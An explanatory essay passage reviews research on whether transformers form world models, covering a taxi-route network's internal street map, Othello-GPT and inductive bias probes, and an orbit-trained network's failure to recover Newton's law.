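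They tested the streets separately. They added the direction for one intersection to otherwise averaged activations, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. For 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets, it was the correct next intersection out of more than 4,500 candidates. This test provides evidence about transitions, which decoding a position can't, but that evidence is less complete than the evidence about positions because almost a quarter of the streets failed.

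The network represents the compass direction to the taxi's destination as well as the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this directional information, more than 99 per cent of turns remained legal, but the share of long trips that reached their destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

The failures occur because the directions that represent thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activation space, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a different intersection can become stronger. This is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. But if the two intersections allow different turns, the network may choose an illegal one.

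The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary test routes, but 5.4 per cent of those in trips like the ones used for the reconstructed map, where they accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal turns.

Beckmann and colleagues also reexamined the compression test. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, their method read the correct shared intersection after both routes. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination further away. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the method still read the shared intersection correctly in 99.8 per cent of cases. For this network, the test therefore mostly measures how well the network handles long continuations, and hardly measures whether it recognises that two routes have reached the same place.

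Adding the direction for the true intersection after every turn raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with forced detours from 63 to 72 per cent. This is limited evidence about what causes illegal turns, because the directions also encode which turns are legal, so adding the correct one should prevent illegal turns whatever their cause. A better test removed the competing signals and left the true one unchanged. Where a similar but wrong intersection had become dominant, this cut the probability of illegal turns by 80 per cent.

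The random-walk network has a largely accurate map and uses it, so the claim by Vafa and colleagues that it is "very far from recovering the true street map" is too strong. But the network is not fully faithful, because it represents the wrong position in unfamiliar situations. Vafa and colleagues' verdict on the other two networks holds up better. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections, and probes predicted the next intersection correctly for 23.5 per cent of legal turns. Their method read that network's current position correctly only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the original probe. The lower figure doesn't mean that the information is missing, because a trained probe can ignore other activity that disturbs a comparison of averages.

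Other researchers have tried to train better networks on the same routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a network with 48 narrow layers and 88 million parameters, and also trained it to predict its own next activations. Beckmann and colleagues compared a network of this shape with the original network, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On routes with the most severe detours, the original completed 63.1 per cent, while the smaller network completed 77.5 per cent without the extra objective and 78.5 per cent with it. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks trained on shortest routes to predict several turns at once achieve better compression and are more robust to rare detours.

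### Learning a new task from a few examples

Another way to test a world model is to see how a network learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) do this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a method they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when several fit the examples.

In the three-crossing town, we could label A and C with 1 and B with 0, then train the network further on a few routes, each with the label of the crossing where it ends. A network that relies on its map should give a new route to B the label 0. Repeating this with many random labellings yields two scores. If m(x) is the network's answer for route x, they are based on

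agreement within a state = P[m(x) = m(x′)], for routes that end in the same state

difference between states = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′)], for routes that end in different states

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect performance. They used 100 sets of 100 examples each. Unlike an ordinary probe, the method does not depend on how the experimenter describes the state, so labeling Othello pieces "black or white" gives the same result as labeling them "mine or yours".

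A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for agreement on the same board and 0.62 for difference between boards. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training had not made the network rely more on the board. The positions tested were rather special, since they all came from different orderings of the same ten opening moves.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network groups boards by their legal moves. Different boards can have the same legal moves, because flipping a disc does not always change them. The difference score was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones, which supports this. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the boards that the networks got wrong also often had exactly the right legal moves.

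This is consistent with the editing experiments, because Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board mainly in the middle layers, whereas a new task usually begins with a new output step after the last layer, where the board may already be hard to find. The taxi network shows that a network can group states by their legal moves and still distinguish them. The activations for 91 per cent of intersections were closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns, yet Beckmann and colleagues could identify almost every intersection.

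Another result from Vafa and colleagues suggests that information about the board remains available in the network. With more training data, the Othello transformer learned to report which colour has more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, while an untrained copy reached 75.4 per cent. Something the network had learned from the game helped it answer a question about the board that has nothing to do with legal moves.

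### Forces from orbits

The same method gave a more striking result for planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals, it predicted their next positions with an R² above 0.9999.

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict positions. Newton explained them with a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

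F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

If the network had learned Newton's theory, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict this force. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true forces at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. One of the formulas it found for the network's predictions was

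F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] · 1 / (1/r + m₂)

The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. It recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple method, which received the true masses and positions and predicted the force from the two most similar training examples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. The five formulas show that the network's predictions were not Newtonian, but they don't show that it has five laws. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for numbers that follow no law, and three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all.

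The test of force strength also asks for something that the orbits hardly reveal. A planet's acceleration is

F / m₁ = G m₂ / r²

so its own mass cancels out. The planets in the simulation have at most 0.2 per cent of their star's mass, and their paths would look practically the same if they were ten times lighter. No network could work out m₁ from such a path, while the simple method received it directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from every test system in the training data, which in principle fixes the missing constant. They also tried systems of two bodies with comparable masses, whose motion does reveal them, and again found a wrong law. The poor results for our own solar system don't depend on the masses either, because there the researchers had scaled the forces for each planet. The negative result therefore survives, although the comparison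 with the simple method exaggerates it.

### Two replies about the planets

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals are neighbours. A linear probe on the vectors for these words recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, too imprecisely to compute a distance reliably.

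Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to stop errors from building up. When the network could use the last 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). They call this network Keplerian. When it could use only the last two positions, which they call the Newtonian network, the pattern reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, so training for accurate prediction alone does not favor representing forces.

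The near-perfect force probe is less surprising than it seems. For a short time step Δt, the acceleration a satisfies approximately

a ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

where r(t) is the planet's position at time t. This is a weighted sum of the two positions that the network receives and the one that it predicts. A linear probe could therefore find the force in any network that solves the task from two positions, whether or not the network computes a force as a separate step. Liu and colleagues did no interventions, so their result establishes only that the force is decodable.

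Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the further training itself because it changes the network's weights and so may destroy the knowledge the experimenter wants to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that further training greatly altered the later layers, which lost information about speed and distance and came to rely on constants such as mass. Linear probes on the unchanged network recovered the inverse-square relation, with correlations above 0.9 in systems unlike the training data.

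The two sides measure different things. The probes suggest that the unchanged network contains information about the force, while the original experiment shows that a network trained on a few examples does not use it. The second finding matters more to someone who hopes to reuse a trained network on a new physics problem. But failure on a new task is ambiguous evidence about what the network learned from the orbits, because the learning procedure could be at fault.

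### Small networks and human maps

All of these networks are small by current standards, and each learned from a single kind of data. Size alone does not explain the taxi results, since a network with 88 million parameters handled detours better than one with 1.5 billion. There is little evidence on general language models, and it is dated. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression score of only 0.21. In 2025, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten of 450 force values, without identifying the values as forces, and most of the predictions were poor. Newer models have replaced all of these, so neither result is strong evidence about current ones.

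People might also fail these tests. An experienced taxi driver who forgot a single one-way street could fail the compression test, and people who confidently but wrongly place Reno east of San Diego still find their way around. Most human knowledge of a city would be incoherent by the standard of these tests, which is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that a network has no map.

It is a weaker defence of the networks' reliability, because a driver who gets lost can read a street sign and correct the mistake, whereas the taxi network receives only its own list of turns. It would be fairer to compare the network with a blindfolded driver, or to give the network an occasional street name. If Beckmann and colleagues are right about the random-walk network, a few street names on a long trip should prevent most of its illegal turns. They should help the network trained on shortest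 routes much less, because its map of the streets seems to be poor.
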